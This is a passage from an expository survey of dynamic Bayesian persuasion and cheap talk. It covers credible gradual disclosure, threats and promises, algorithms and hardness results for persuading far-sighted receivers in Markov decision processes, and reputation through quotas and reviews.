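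Suppose the platform gains from each extra period of the user's attention, but less each time. Its best plan is to say nothing for three periods and then reveal everything. But when the third period comes, the user's earlier waiting no longer affects her decision to stay, and the platform would rather give her just enough information to keep her watching.

Koh and Sanguanmoo solve this by releasing the information gradually. After one period, the user's belief moves to 2/9 or 7/9, after two periods to 1/9 or 8/9, and after three she learns the truth. At each point, her chance of error if she decides immediately equals the cost of waiting for the truth. With two periods left, for instance, both are 2/9. The platform therefore cannot offer her any less than planned without losing her. If there were a continuation that she would accept and the platform preferred, the platform could have built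 it into the original plan, so that plan would not have been the best one.

The method works because the platform can't take information back. A user who has become more certain will demand more from then on, which constrains the platform's later choices. By contrast, a firm that pays in advance to prove its good faith may later find a way to recover the money.

*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) extends the result to any preferences of the principal and receiver, provided that the state is fixed, the principal can disclose anything about it from the start, and there are finitely many dates. It also shows that in continuous time the principal can get as close to this result as he likes.

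The analysis begins with plans in which the receiver hears only "continue" until she should stop. Such plans give her as little information as possible along the way, which makes her keen to wait but may tempt the principal to change course. If so, he can make the plan credible by releasing as much information early on as he can without making her stop. His payoff stays the same because she stops at the same times and with the same beliefs.

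The principal in these models can commit slightly further ahead than the one in the signal-picking game, because he announces the next signal's design before the receiver decides whether to wait for it. So even the gradual plan needs a short promise, for example that the user will learn the truth after one more period, but it needs no promise beyond the next signal.

The result can fail when the state changes over time, because the principal may need to release information that does not exist yet. Koh and colleagues' example is a far-sighted version of Ely's worker with the email alerts. Her employer cannot make a promise credible by telling her today about an email that will arrive tomorrow, so the best plan requires full commitment. The state also changes in the detection game, but there the fixed rate of exchange makes the promise unnecessary.

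A promise of information can persuade the receiver to wait but not to hurry, because once she has the information she is free to keep waiting. Koh and colleagues show that if the principal always wants her to stop at least as early as she would choose to herself, he should make all his disclosures at the start. His problem is then the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

### Are such threats an abuse?

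Tang and Subramanian regard a threat like the one in their two-stage example as an abuse of the power to commit. They think a principal should use that power to disclose information efficiently, and that a health authority should persuade people to wear masks rather than threaten them. The payoffs in the example support this view, since the receiver loses 499 so that the principal can gain 0.01. But Tang and Subramanian chose extreme numbers, and the example does not indicate how often a real principal could make such a threat.

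Sequential commitment, the proposed remedy, also rules out useful promises. The prosecutor with two cases gained from his promise without making the judge worse off. In the original machine example, the promise of full disclosure benefited both sides.

A narrower rule, under which the principal can commit to disclosing information but not to withholding it, could separate the two examples. The prosecutor could still promise to reveal everything in the second case if the judge convicts in the first, because if she doesn't, he does what suits him at the time and needs no commitment to withhold. Tang and Subramanian's principal would lose his threat to withhold the state at stage 2, because he would want to reveal it even to a receiver who had disobeyed him.

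Sequential commitment does not eliminate every threat either. If we change the two-stage example so that the principal earns the same amount at stage 2 whatever the receiver does, he loses nothing by staying silent. There is then an equilibrium in which he informs her only if she obeyed. Tang and Subramanian's recursion does not produce this equilibrium, because the principal's experiment depends on the receiver's past action as well as on the belief, but the rules of their game allow it. A map service with no stake in whether a driver reaches her next destination could make the same threat credibly.

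The receiver may have more power than these models assume. *Information Bargaining* argues that in a long relationship the principal does not automatically commit first. The receiver can also commit to a rule for her actions, or refuse to cooperate for a while to push him to be more honest. In the two-stage example, if she could first bind herself to choosing a or c at stage 1, his threat would be pointless. He would reveal the state at both stages and she would keep her 501.01. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who can commit first, and the standard model assumes it is the principal.

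A principal can also respond to disobedience by providing more information. In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2023) consider a large group of people who each benefit more from an action, such as leaving their money in a bank, when more of the others choose it. Each person can change their choice only at random moments. The policymaker says nothing while enough people leave their money in. If too many withdraw, she releases a public signal that will probably make people slightly more confident but has a small chance of making them much less confident. She repeats such signals until leaving the money in is best whatever the others do.

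Everyone expects the policymaker to release the signals if a run begins, so nobody has a reason to join one. She wants to release them at that point, except in a few situations where she could gain a negligible amount by doing something else, whereas carrying out a threat usually means doing something one would rather avoid. She can therefore prevent the run without long-term commitment, as long as her preferred action is not one that people would reject whatever others did.

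## Computing a committed plan against a far-sighted receiver

Promises and threats give a principal with full commitment many more plans to choose from, which makes the best one harder to find. In the detection game, Farhadi and Teneketzis reduced the search to a threshold period and one probability. Computer scientists have studied a more general problem, mostly using Gan and colleagues' model, in which both players see the state and only the principal sees a new parameter each period.

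Gan and colleagues' method for a myopic receiver runs in polynomial time (its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). The method does not work for a far-sighted receiver.

### A receiver who comes back for more

Gan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game that has three states, here called the start, the halfway point and the finish. At the start, the parameter has two equally likely values, and the receiver can either bet on one of them or take a safe option that gives her 0.1 and the principal 0. A correct bet gives both players 1, while a wrong bet gives her −1 and the principal 0. She moves to the halfway point after any bet, right or wrong.

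At the halfway point, the receiver can continue to the finish, which earns her 0.1 and the principal 10, or return to the start, which earns neither anything. Each period counts half as much as the one before. Without information, a bet earns her nothing on average, so she takes the safe option and the principal earns 0.

Suppose the principal always reveals the parameter. A myopic receiver bets correctly and then goes on to the finish for the 0.1. The principal earns 1 + 10 ÷ 2 = 6.

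A far-sighted receiver turns back at the halfway point because another winning bet next period is worth 0.5 to her now. She therefore alternates between the two states forever, and the principal earns 1 every second period, for a discounted total of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

He can earn more by giving less accurate advice. In one plan that Gan and colleagues describe, he names the winning bet 10 per cent of the time and otherwise names one at random, so he is right 55 per cent of the time. She earns 0.1 on average by following this advice. Going back for another round is then worth (0.1 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 for going on. She therefore goes on to the finish, and he earns 0.55 + 5 = 5.55. He can raise his accuracy to 57.5 per cent, and his payoff to 5.575, before going back becomes worth as much as going on.

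He does better still if he remembers what she has done. He can reveal the parameter on her first visit to the start but commit to telling her nothing more if she turns back. Going back would then leave her with only the safe option, which is worth 0.05 after discounting, so she goes on to the finish and he earns the full 6.

### Why the best memoryless plan is hard to find

Under a memoryless plan (the papers call it Markovian), the principal's advice depends only on the current state and parameter. Gan and colleagues prove that the best memoryless plan is hard even to approximate in general. Let λ be the number of states in which the parameter is uncertain. For any constant η > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the principal a share of 1/λ^(1−η) of the best memoryless plan's payoff, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also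 quick to solve. Most experts think this is false, but nobody has proved it either way.) The share that such an algorithm could guarantee therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/λ, or faster, as the number of uncertain states grows. The result holds even if the parameter has only two possible values.

The proof starts from the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a network such that no two are linked. Even rough approximations to this problem were already known to be NP-hard. Gan and colleagues turn any such network into a persuasion problem in which a good memoryless plan would reveal a large independent set. This is possible because states interfere with each other. As in the three-state game, good advice in one state gives the receiver a reason to go there, which can undermine the principal's aim in a neighbouring state.

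Gan and colleagues' result concerns games that never end. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for games with a last period. (MDPs are Markov decision processes.) Its construction is easier to follow, particularly if we retell it as a story about a driver and a ride-hailing platform.

Half the time, the driver starts at a depot. She can go home, which earns her 1, or run an unpaid errand that earns the platform 1 and leaves her at a station. The other half of the time, she arrives at the station without running an errand. A passenger is waiting at one of the station's two taxi ranks, each equally likely, and only the platform knows which. Going to the right rank earns her 1, and going to the wrong one earns her nothing. She can also take a fixed job that earns her and the platform 1/2 each. If she has no information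 about which rank is right, she is willing to take the fixed job.

A driver at the depot will run the errand only if she expects to earn 1 at the station, so the platform would always have to tell her the right rank. A memoryless platform must then tell every driver at the station, including those who never ran an errand, and it loses the 1/2 it would have earned from their fixed jobs. Its expected payoff is 1/2 if it always tells and 1/4 if it never does.

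Now suppose there are n stations, with roads between them. An errand leaves the driver on a random road, and she chooses which end to drive to. Drivers who have not run an errand arrive at a random station. To make the errand worthwhile, the platform must reveal the right rank at one end or the other of every road. A set of stations that touches every road is called a vertex cover. If the platform uses a cover of k stations, its payoff is

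1/2 + 1/4 × (1 − k/n) = 3/4 − k/(4n),

so it wants the smallest cover. With four stations that are all linked to each other, it needs three of them and earns 9/16. In larger networks, finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, and so is getting within a certain percentage of it, even if each station is on only three roads. Bernasconi and colleagues conclude that getting within some fixed percentage of the best payoff with a memoryless plan is NP-hard too, even if the receiver tolerates advice that is slightly bad for her.

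### Falling silent after disobedience

Gan and colleagues get around the difficulty by first considering a different receiver, whom they call advice-myopic. She cares about the future but always assumes that the advice she has just received is the last she will get. They suggest that people may often plan this way.

Let V̂(s) be the most she can expect to earn from state s onwards without any advice. Computing it is an ordinary Markov decision problem, in which she averages her payoffs over the unknown parameter. As before, let x(θ, a) be the joint probability that the parameter is θ and the principal recommends a. The advice-myopic receiver follows a recommendation of a if, for every alternative b,

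Σ x(θ, a) × [r^B(s, θ, a) + γ^B Σ P(s, a, s′) V̂(s′)] ≥ Σ x(θ, a) × [r^B(s, θ, b) + γ^B Σ P(s, b, s′) V̂(s′)].

Here γ^B is her discount factor, the outer sums run over the parameters θ, and the inner sums run over the next states s′. The numbers V̂(s′) do not depend on the principal's plan, so these conditions are linear in x and separate for each state. The rest of the computation is the same as for a myopic receiver and takes polynomial time.

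The principal can use the resulting plan on a far-sighted receiver if he adds a threat to stop advising her permanently the first time she disobeys. Disobeying then leaves her with V̂, while obeying leaves her with at least V̂ because the later advice is also worth following. She therefore has at least as much reason to obey as the advice-myopic receiver did, and the principal is guaranteed the same payoff. In the three-state game, that payoff is 6. An advice-myopic receiver goes on to the finish of her own accord because she expects no help with a second bet.

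The threat of silence works only if the principal can fully commit to it. If the far-sighted receiver did return to the start, the principal would rather advise her again and earn 1 from her bet than stay silent and earn nothing from the safe option.

This guarantee can also fall well short of the best possible payoff, because the computation leaves out the value of the advice the receiver will get later if she obeys. An advice-myopic driver at the depot expects to earn only 1/2 at the station, so she goes home. The platform earns 1/4 overall, compared with 1/2 from a memoryless plan that always reveals the right rank. Threatening to withhold advice makes no difference, since she won't need it at home.

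The receiver's patience helps the principal in some problems and hurts him in others. Li and Lin prove that in their repeated problem, his best payoff never falls as the receiver becomes more patient. She puts more weight on the advice she would lose by disobeying, so she still follows any plan she would have followed when less patient. When her actions change the system, patience can also make her want to move to a state the principal would rather she avoided, as in the three-state game, where a principal without memory earns 6 from a myopic receiver but at most 5.575 from the far-sighted one.

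### What memory adds

The ride-hailing platform can solve its problem by tracking where each driver came from. It reveals the right rank to drivers who have run an errand and tells the rest nothing. Drivers at the depot then run the errand and the others take the fixed job, so the platform earns 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The same plan works with any number of stations, and the platform no longer needs to find a vertex cover.

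Bernasconi and colleagues argue that earlier work was wrong to look for memoryless plans. In an ordinary Markov decision process, memory is unnecessary because the best action depends only on the current state. A committed principal needs memory because the receiver's earlier choices depended on what the principal promised to do later. For example, the platform has to know whether a driver gave up 1 at the depot to know what it owes her at the station. In Tang and Subramanian's equilibrium, the principal can ignore the past because he has made no promises about later periods.

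Bernasconi and colleagues' own example has three periods, and they also interpret it as ride-hailing. A driver can reach an airport outside the city with a paying passenger or with an empty car. Without advice, she can expect to earn 10 with the passenger and 0 without.

If the platform has to treat all drivers at the airport alike, its best plan is to give them the same recommendation whatever the parameter is, so drivers learn nothing about the parameter. Driving to the airport empty is then not worthwhile, so the platform advises drivers without passengers not to come. The platform earns 25 from this plan.

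If the principal remembers how each driver arrived, it can keep the uninformative recommendation for drivers who came with a passenger. For those who came empty, it can let the recommendation depend on the parameter, which makes their trip worthwhile and raises the principal's payoff to 30. Bernasconi and colleagues suggest that in practice a platform could guarantee a quick match to drivers who arrived empty, even if the fare is low.

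### A promise in place of the history

A plan that uses the full history quickly becomes too long to write down. With ten states and ten actions, five periods can unfold in ten billion ways. Bernasconi and colleagues show that the principal can replace the history with a single number, which they call a promise. If the promise is ι, the receiver can expect to earn at least ι in total from now on if she follows his advice. At the start he owes her nothing, so the promise is 0.

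In each period, the principal looks at the state s and the promise ι he has already made to the receiver. The plan then specifies the probabilities x(θ, a), as before, and a new promise q(a, s′) for each action a he might recommend and each possible next state s′. The plan must satisfy two conditions. The first is honesty, which requires that what the receiver gets today plus what he promises her for tomorrow be at least ι on average.

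Σ x(θ, a) × [r^B(s, θ, a) + Σ P(s, θ, a, s′) q(a, s′)] ≥ ι

The outer sum runs over all parameters and actions. (In this model, the parameter may also affect the next state, so it appears in P. There is no discounting.) The second condition is obedience. For every recommended action a and every alternative b,

Σ x(θ, a) × [r^B(s, θ, a) + Σ P(s, θ, a, s′) q(a, s′)] ≥ Σ x(θ, a) × [r^B(s, θ, b) + Σ P(s, θ, b, s′) V̂(s′)],

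where the outer sums now run only over the parameters. The right-hand side contains Gan and colleagues' threat: a receiver who disobeys gets no more advice and is left with V̂, computed for the periods that remain. The left-hand side adds what their method left out, the value of future advice to a receiver who obeys.

Both conditions involve only the current period and the next promise. This is enough because, working backward from the last period, each promise is kept if the later ones are. In the last period, the receiver gets what the principal owes her directly from her payoff. In the second-to-last period, she gets that period's payoff plus a promise that he is sure to keep, and so on back to the start. She can therefore decide whether to obey by comparing promises, without working out the rest of the plan.

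The principal can base his plan on only the period, the current state and the receiver's expected payoff from then on, without lowering his own payoff. Suppose two histories match on all three. The principal can then use whichever continuation gives him the higher payoff after both histories. This doesn't change the receiver's earlier choices, because the continuation affects them only through her expected payoff, which stays the same.

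To find the best plan, the algorithm fills in a table for each period, starting from the last. The entry M_t(s, ι) is the most the principal can earn from period t onwards if the state is s and he owes the receiver ι:

M_t(s, ι) = max Σ x(θ, a) × [r^A(s, θ, a) + Σ P(s, θ, a, s′) M_{t+1}(s′, q(a, s′))],

where the maximum is over all x and q that satisfy the two conditions. If he cannot deliver ι, the entry is minus infinity, so the algorithm never makes that promise.

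With a single station, the driver example needs only a small table. If the platform reveals the right rank with some probability and otherwise recommends the fixed job, its options at the station are:

| What it owes the driver | How often it reveals the right rank | Its payoff at the station |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Never | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Half the time | 0.25 |
| 1 | Always | 0 |
| More than 1 | (impossible) | Minus infinity |

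One period earlier, a driver at the depot can earn 1 by going home. The obedience condition for the errand is therefore q ≥ 1, and the platform promises her exactly 1. It earns 1 from the errand and 0 at the station. A driver who arrives without running an errand has been promised 0, and the platform earns 0.5 from her. The average is again 3/4.

### Rounding the promises

Each period's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a promise over H periods could be any number from 0 to H, and the tables would have infinitely many entries. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore allow only promises on a grid, with a step of δ = ε/(2H) to reach a chosen tolerance ε. With ten periods and a tolerance of 0.1, the step is 0.005, which gives 2,001 possible promises for each state in each period. With ten states, the algorithm has to fill in about 200,000 entries.

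Each entry is still awkward to compute, because the problem multiplies the probability of each recommendation by its promise, and the promise must lie on the grid. The algorithm therefore first lets the principal attach a lottery over promises to each recommendation. The unknowns are then the joint probabilities of parameters, recommendations and promises, and the problem becomes a linear program of manageable size.

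The algorithm then replaces each lottery with its average, rounded down to the grid. The principal loses nothing from this because the tables are concave in the promise, so he earns at least as much from the average promise as he would expect to earn from the lottery.

The receiver can lose up to δ in each period from this rounding. The algorithm also lets the principal fall one step short of each promise, so that the grid does not exclude the best plan, and the receiver can lose up to δ more per period as a result. Over H periods, the two losses add up to at most 2δH, which equals ε because the step is δ = ε/(2H). The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε.

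### What "ε-persuasive" gives up

The algorithm's plan earns the principal at least as much as the best plan that a strictly rational receiver would obey. But the plan is only ε-persuasive, meaning that following a recommendation may earn the receiver up to ε less than her best alternative. Bernasconi and colleagues assume that she follows it anyway.

If she doesn't, the principal may lose far more than ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the platform reveals the right rank to drivers who have run an errand only 80 per cent of the time, which gives them 0.9 at the station. If the drivers at the depot go along with this, the platform earns 1.1 from each of them instead of 1. If they notice the shortfall and care about it, they go home and the platform earns nothing from them. The platform can't add a safety margin, because 1 is the most a driver can earn at the station.

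The preprint's definition of ε-persuasive is weaker than the published one. The published version requires that the receiver lose at most ε by following any recommendation she gets. The preprint multiplies this loss by the probability of the recommendation before comparing it with ε. If ε = 0.01 and the principal makes a recommendation only 1 per cent of the time, the receiver could lose as much as 1 by following it, and she might well overlook a loss of 0.01 but not one that large.

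If the receiver is strictly better off following every recommendation in a plan than disobeying, she will still obey when the promises contain small errors. Exact obedience is harder to achieve when the best plan leaves her exactly indifferent. This is common, because a principal whose interests conflict with hers usually gives her no more than he has to.

### Information as payment for effort

In the driver example, the platform rewards the driver for the errand with information. Economists have studied such rewards in models where they can work out the best plan by hand. Contract theorists have long used a worker's promised future payoff as a summary of her history, although the reward in their models is usually money.

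In Ely and Szydlowski's model, an employee does not know how much work a promotion will take. The firm first tells her just enough to make her hopeful that the task is easy, so that she starts. If the task is hard, the firm tells her only once she has done so much that finishing is worth her while. She then completes a task she would never have begun if she had known the truth.

Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, considers a principal who observes a changing state and a receiver who acts repeatedly. The principal's best plan is to report the state with a delay that shrinks over time and eventually disappears. Even when the receiver is fully up to date, the principal has some influence over her because he can threaten to conceal future changes.

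These models differ from Gan and colleagues' in the information the principal can offer as a reward. Ely and Szydlowski's firm has no more information to offer the employee once it has told her how hard the task is. Ball's principal can keep offering information because the state keeps changing. In Gan and colleagues' model, new hidden information is drawn independently each period, so the principal can track what he has promised the receiver with a single number. If the hidden information persisted, he would also have to track what the receiver already believed.

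### Remembering only the last few periods

Fan and Shen (2024), in *A Fast Algorithm for k-Memory Messaging Scheme Design in Dynamic Environments with Uncertainty*, look for plans in which the principal's advice depends only on the last k periods. In their model, only the principal sees the current state, but the receiver can infer it from her payoff after acting, so both players start each period knowing the previous state and action. Fan and Shen show that finding the best plan with k = 1 is equivalent to Gan and colleagues' memoryless problem, so it is just as hard. They also show that if the principal remembers only k periods, the receiver gains nothing by remembering more.

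The exact problem is a bilinear program because the principal chooses both the probability of today's message and the value of later messages, and the receiver's reason to obey today depends on the product of the two. Fan and Shen avoid such products by cutting the game off after a fixed number of periods, usually 100, and working backwards. For each possible recent history, they solve a linear program that takes the already computed value of later periods as given. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, the periods after the 100th carry only about 0.003 per cent of the total weight.

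They tested this method on randomly generated games, 20 of each size, and compared it with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, with a limit of 30 minutes for each bilinear program. Their method took about half a second for games with two states and two actions and 25 seconds for games with five of each. It could handle games with twelve of each within half an hour. Gurobi often failed to find any usable plan for the larger games. With five states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it found one in only 8 of the 20 games.

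When Gurobi found a plan, the principal earned about the same with either method. Fan and Shen call this result comparable to the optimal solution, but Gurobi hardly ever finished solving a program, even for the smallest games. The comparison is therefore usually with the best plan Gurobi had found when its time ran out, and the plans from both methods could be well below the optimum.

The backward method can also be expected to miss the best plan in some games because, as in Sun and Nayyar's example of the receiver deciding whether to join a project, it leaves out any promise that the principal would later prefer to break. In the driver example, the method would start at the station, where the platform does best by revealing nothing. Given that, no driver would run the errand, and the platform would earn 1/4 instead of 3/4.

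A longer memory should not help this method either. The linear program for a given history depends only on the last state and action, and by backward induction so do the values it uses for later periods. Unless there are ties, the method should therefore find the same plan for every k. Fan and Shen nevertheless report that a longer memory raised the principal's payoff when the discount factor was high. This gain may come partly from the choice of games, because they averaged only over those for which Gurobi had found a plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, Gurobi found plans for all 20 of the smallest games when k = 1 but for only 13 when k = 4.

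Fan and Shen also describe a version in which the principal permanently stops informing a receiver who disobeys. She then has more to lose by disobeying, so he has more plans to choose from, but this version still excludes the promise that the platform needs to make at the depot. Bernasconi and colleagues' tables can represent that promise because they record, for every amount of value the principal might have promised the receiver, how much of his own payoff he would give up to deliver it.

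## When the principal cannot commit

These promises work only because the principal has to keep them. Suppose he cannot commit to anything, even to reporting today's result honestly. The prosecutor investigates in private, learns whether the defendant is guilty, and then tells the judge whatever he likes.

If one report were more likely than another to lead to a conviction, he would make it in every case, so every report he makes must lead to a conviction with the same probability. If that probability were above zero, the judge's belief in guilt would have to be at least 0.5 after every report, which is impossible because her beliefs average 0.3. She therefore never convicts, and the conviction rate falls from 60 per cent to 0. She is right 70 per cent of the time, as before. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium because the messages carry no information.

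Cheap talk can work better when there are more than two actions. In an example from *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, a think tank earns 2 if a lawmaker passes reform B, 1 if she passes reform A, and nothing if she passes neither. One reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if she is at least 75 per cent sure it is good. With commitment, the think tank recommends B whenever B is good and a third of the time when A is good, and earns 5/3 on average.

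Without commitment, the think tank would recommend B every time if the receiver always followed its advice. But a recommendation to pass B leaves her exactly 75 per cent sure, so she is indifferent between passing B and passing nothing. If she passes it half the time, both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to lie. A payoff of 1 is the most it can get from a single round of cheap talk.

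### A rule that must be a best reply to itself

Vasal studies a controlled Markov process in which the principal cannot commit. Both players know the past messages, the receiver's actions and her payoffs, but only the principal sees the state.

The method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players know and summarises it in a belief μ. From μ, the coordinator works out a message rule γ(s | x), the probability of sending message s in state x. The principal sees the state and applies the rule. The receiver's action likewise depends only on her belief ν after the message. One can then work backwards from the last period, belief by belief, as in the signal-picking game.

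The receiver solves an ordinary optimisation problem, choosing the action that maximises her current payoff plus the value to her of the belief that action leads to. She knows nothing that the principal doesn't, so the principal has nothing to infer from her choice.

The principal's part is harder. Suppose the receiver expects him to use the rule γ*. She will interpret every message by that rule, whatever he actually does, because she never sees how he chooses his messages. Let ν*(s) be her belief after message s, and a(ν) her action at belief ν. In each state x, every message that γ* uses must maximise

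r^A(x, a(ν*(s))) + δ × (his expected value from the next period on, given x and ν*(s)),

where r^A is his payoff and δ the discount factor. The rule γ* determines the beliefs ν*, and it must also be his best reply to them. Mathematicians call such a rule a fixed point.

The prosecutor's experiment fails this test. If the judge expects him to call three in seven innocent defendants guilty, she convicts everyone he calls guilty, so he would rather call every defendant guilty.

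Whether a rule passes can depend on how the receiver's actions move the system. Suppose the repairable machine has two periods left and the manufacturer sees its condition. If he earns 1 each time the machine runs, he will call a broken machine good, so the operator ignores him. If he earns 1 only when a working machine runs, he will tell the truth, because calling a broken machine good would earn him nothing in either period, while an honest report leads the operator to repair it, so he earns 1 in the next period.

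### When no rule passes

Vasal shows that any solution of these equations is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but does not prove that a solution exists. In this game, a trivial solution always exists. If the principal's rule ignores the state, every message leaves the belief at μ, so he is indifferent between messages and the rule is a best reply to itself.

An informative solution is harder to find, because the method fixes the receiver's action at every belief before solving the principal's problem. If the lawmaker always passes B when she is exactly 75 per cent sure, the think tank will always recommend B, and the equilibrium in which it earned 1 no longer exists. Breaking ties in the principal's favour ensured that he had a best experiment under commitment, but without commitment it can make him lose credibility.

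When messages affect payoffs directly, there may be no solution. Suppose every false report lowers the prosecutor's payoff by 0.5, and the judge convicts when her belief that the defendant is guilty is exactly 0.5. The prosecutor never lies about a guilty defendant. If the judge expects him to lie about at most three in seven innocent defendants, she convicts after a "guilty" report. Each lie then gains him 1 and loses him 0.5, so he would lie about every innocent defendant. If she expects him to lie more often than that, she acquits, and he would never lie. Her expectation is wrong in both cases, so this example has no solution.

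There is a solution if she convicts exactly half the time at a belief of 0.5, because his gain from lying then equals his loss. But in a longer game, her response at a given belief has to work for every history that leads to that belief, and such a response may not exist. Tang and Subramanian avoid this difficulty because their receiver sees the experiment rather than having to guess it.

### Optimal after every history

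In Vasal's other version, the principal announces his message rules and must follow them. The receiver interprets each message by the rule he actually chose, so γ replaces γ* in her beliefs. The principal only has to find the rule with the highest payoff, without solving for a fixed point, and the prosecutor can again win convictions in 60 per cent of cases.

Vasal calls the solution a common perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. It requires the principal's plan to be optimal at the start and after every public history. This rules out the threat to withhold the state in Tang and Subramanian's two-stage example, because carrying it out after the receiver has disobeyed would lower the principal's payoff by about 500.

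Read literally, however, the definition also rules out the plan without the threat, because it compares whole plans and the plan with the threat is better for him by 0.01 at the start. No plan is best both at the start and after she has disobeyed, so the example would have no such equilibrium.

Vasal's recursion still gives an answer, which is to reveal the state at both stages, because it sets each period's rule while holding later rules fixed. In effect, the principal commits for one period at a time, as in the signal-picking game, and so cannot make useful promises or threats about later periods.

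A threat that costs him nothing to carry out would satisfy the definition, although Vasal's recursion, like Tang and Subramanian's, cannot produce it.

### Rationing the principal's reports

One remedy for lying is for the receiver to remember past reports and stop listening to a principal whose record looks suspicious. Strategies based only on the current belief exclude this remedy.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, show how far this can go. One version of their example has an adviser who tells a client each period whether to buy. Good and bad periods are equally likely and independent, and only the adviser can tell them apart. The payoffs are:

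| | Client buys | Client does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Good period | Adviser 2, client 2 | Adviser 1, client 0 |
| Bad period | Adviser 2, client 0 | Adviser 1.5, client 1 |

The adviser always wants her to buy, so in a single period he can tell her nothing credible. She buys anyway, which earns him 2 and her 1 on average.

Now suppose they meet many times, and she allows him equal numbers of "buy" and "don't buy" reports in each long block of periods. Once he uses up one kind, she takes the other action until the block ends. This means he can affect when she buys but no longer how often. He loses 1 from a missed purchase in a good period but only 0.5 in a bad one, so he does best by saying "don't buy" in the bad periods, and he tells the truth nearly all the time. Her payoff is about 1.5 per period, and his is about 1.75, which is less than he would get from babbling.

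Near the end of a block, the client may have to turn down a purchase she would like to make. She does so because the adviser sees her actions and would stop informing her if she broke the rule.

Renault and colleagues characterise the payoffs that very patient players can reach with honest reports and a fixed response to each report. The receiver must get at least her babbling payoff, and the principal must not gain from any misreporting that leaves the frequency of each report unchanged. The principal's condition holds exactly when no permutation of the reports across states raises the sum of his payoffs over the states.

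The theorem also assumes that at least one outcome satisfies both requirements strictly and that the players have a public source of random numbers. The system must be able to get from any state to any other and must not cycle with a fixed period. The receiver's actions must not affect the system, so the result does not extend to the controlled systems that Vasal studies.

If the chance of moving to a new state does not depend on the current state, as is always true with two states, no equilibrium gives payoffs outside this set. Then only how often each state occurs in the long run matters, not how persistent the states are.

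In other systems, the receiver can sometimes do better by also checking the order of the reports. Renault and colleagues give an example in which the state moves one step each period around a circle of five states. If the principal lies today, a truthful report tomorrow may imply an impossible jump. Checking for such jumps can keep him honest even when counting his reports would not.

### A quota for the prosecutor

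The prosecutor does not satisfy the strict condition. He wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so exchanging his reports does not change his payoff.

*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* covers the prosecutor's situation by allowing small departures from optimal play. Suppose the judge hears independent cases in blocks of 100 and treats exactly 60 reports in each block as "guilty". The prosecutor cannot change the number of convictions, so he is willing to apply the 3/7 rule, and he gets the same 60 per cent as with full commitment. The think tank can likewise get its 5/3 if the lawmaker limits its recommendations of B to two-thirds of the total. A principal whose payoff depends on the state can use a quota only for rules whose recommendations he would not want to rearrange across states.

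The difficulty comes at the end of a block. If the prosecutor has called fewer than 60 defendants guilty, the judge has to make up the number by convicting people she believes are innocent. On average, she convicts about two such people per 100 cases. In blocks of 10,000, she convicts about 20, or 0.2 per cent of cases.

She has no incentive to go through with these convictions, because the prosecutor never sees her verdicts and so cannot respond to them. But if she acquitted, he would gain by using up his 60 "guilty" reports early, regardless of the facts, and she could no longer rely on them. The scheme is therefore not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

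Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, require exact optimality. They show that repeated advice without feedback is equivalent to one round of cheap talk in which the expert can also destroy a limited amount of his own payoff. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* notes that, with independent states, repetition then adds nothing for a principal whose payoff does not depend on the state.

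The prosecutor's conviction rate is 60 per cent if the judge will tolerate a mistake in 0.2 per cent of cases, and 0 if she won't. She has little reason to tolerate it, since under the scheme she is right no more than 70 per cent of the time, which she could achieve by ignoring the prosecutor.

### Customers who leave reviews

An online seller usually faces a new customer each time, and no customer has a reason to sacrifice anything for later ones. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask whether reviews can make such a seller credible. In their example, each item has high quality with probability 1/3, independently of the others, and only the seller knows the quality in advance. A customer buys if she thinks the probability of high quality is at least 1/2, and the seller earns 1 per sale.

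With commitment, the seller recommends every good item and half the bad ones, and sells two-thirds of the time. In a single period without commitment, he sells nothing. If public reviews are always accurate, his average payoff is 1/3, half of what he gets with commitment. He will recommend only half the bad items only if he is indifferent between lying and telling the truth about them, so a bad review must lose him as much in future sales as the lie earned. His lies therefore bring no net gain, and his payoff comes only from the good items.

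If reviews are wrong 20 per cent of the time, customers sometimes punish him for honest recommendations too, and his payoff falls to 1/4. Best and Quigley prove that, except in special cases, a public record lets a patient principal match his commitment payoff only if the record is accurate and the best rule under commitment always sends the same message in the same state.

They suggest a simple device for sellers whose best rule involves chance. Before learning the item's quality, the seller shakes a coin in a cup and looks at it. Once he knows the quality, he recommends the item if it is good or the coin shows heads. The customer sees the coin only after deciding whether to buy. To her, he recommends half the bad items at random, but afterwards anyone can check that he followed the rule. With accurate reviews, this gives him the full two-thirds.

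When reviews contain errors, a website can help by hiding the reviews and publishing only a "good" or "bad" rating for the seller. It counts the reviews over a long stretch and, if too many are negative, rates the seller "bad" for a while. Customers must not know how far into the stretch they are, because at some points the seller can safely lie. Without that knowledge, they can judge only his average honesty, and a very patient seller gets arbitrarily close to his commitment payoff. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, similarly finds that coarse summary statistics can support Bayesian persuasion without costly punishments.

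This solution still requires commitment, but from the website, which must stick to its rule for publishing ratings. Best and Quigley argue that this is less demanding, because the website knows nothing about the items and could release the reviews later to prove it followed the rule. But customers may be worse off. Each gains 1/3 on average if accurate public reviews keep the seller honest, and almost nothing under the rating rule that is best for the seller.

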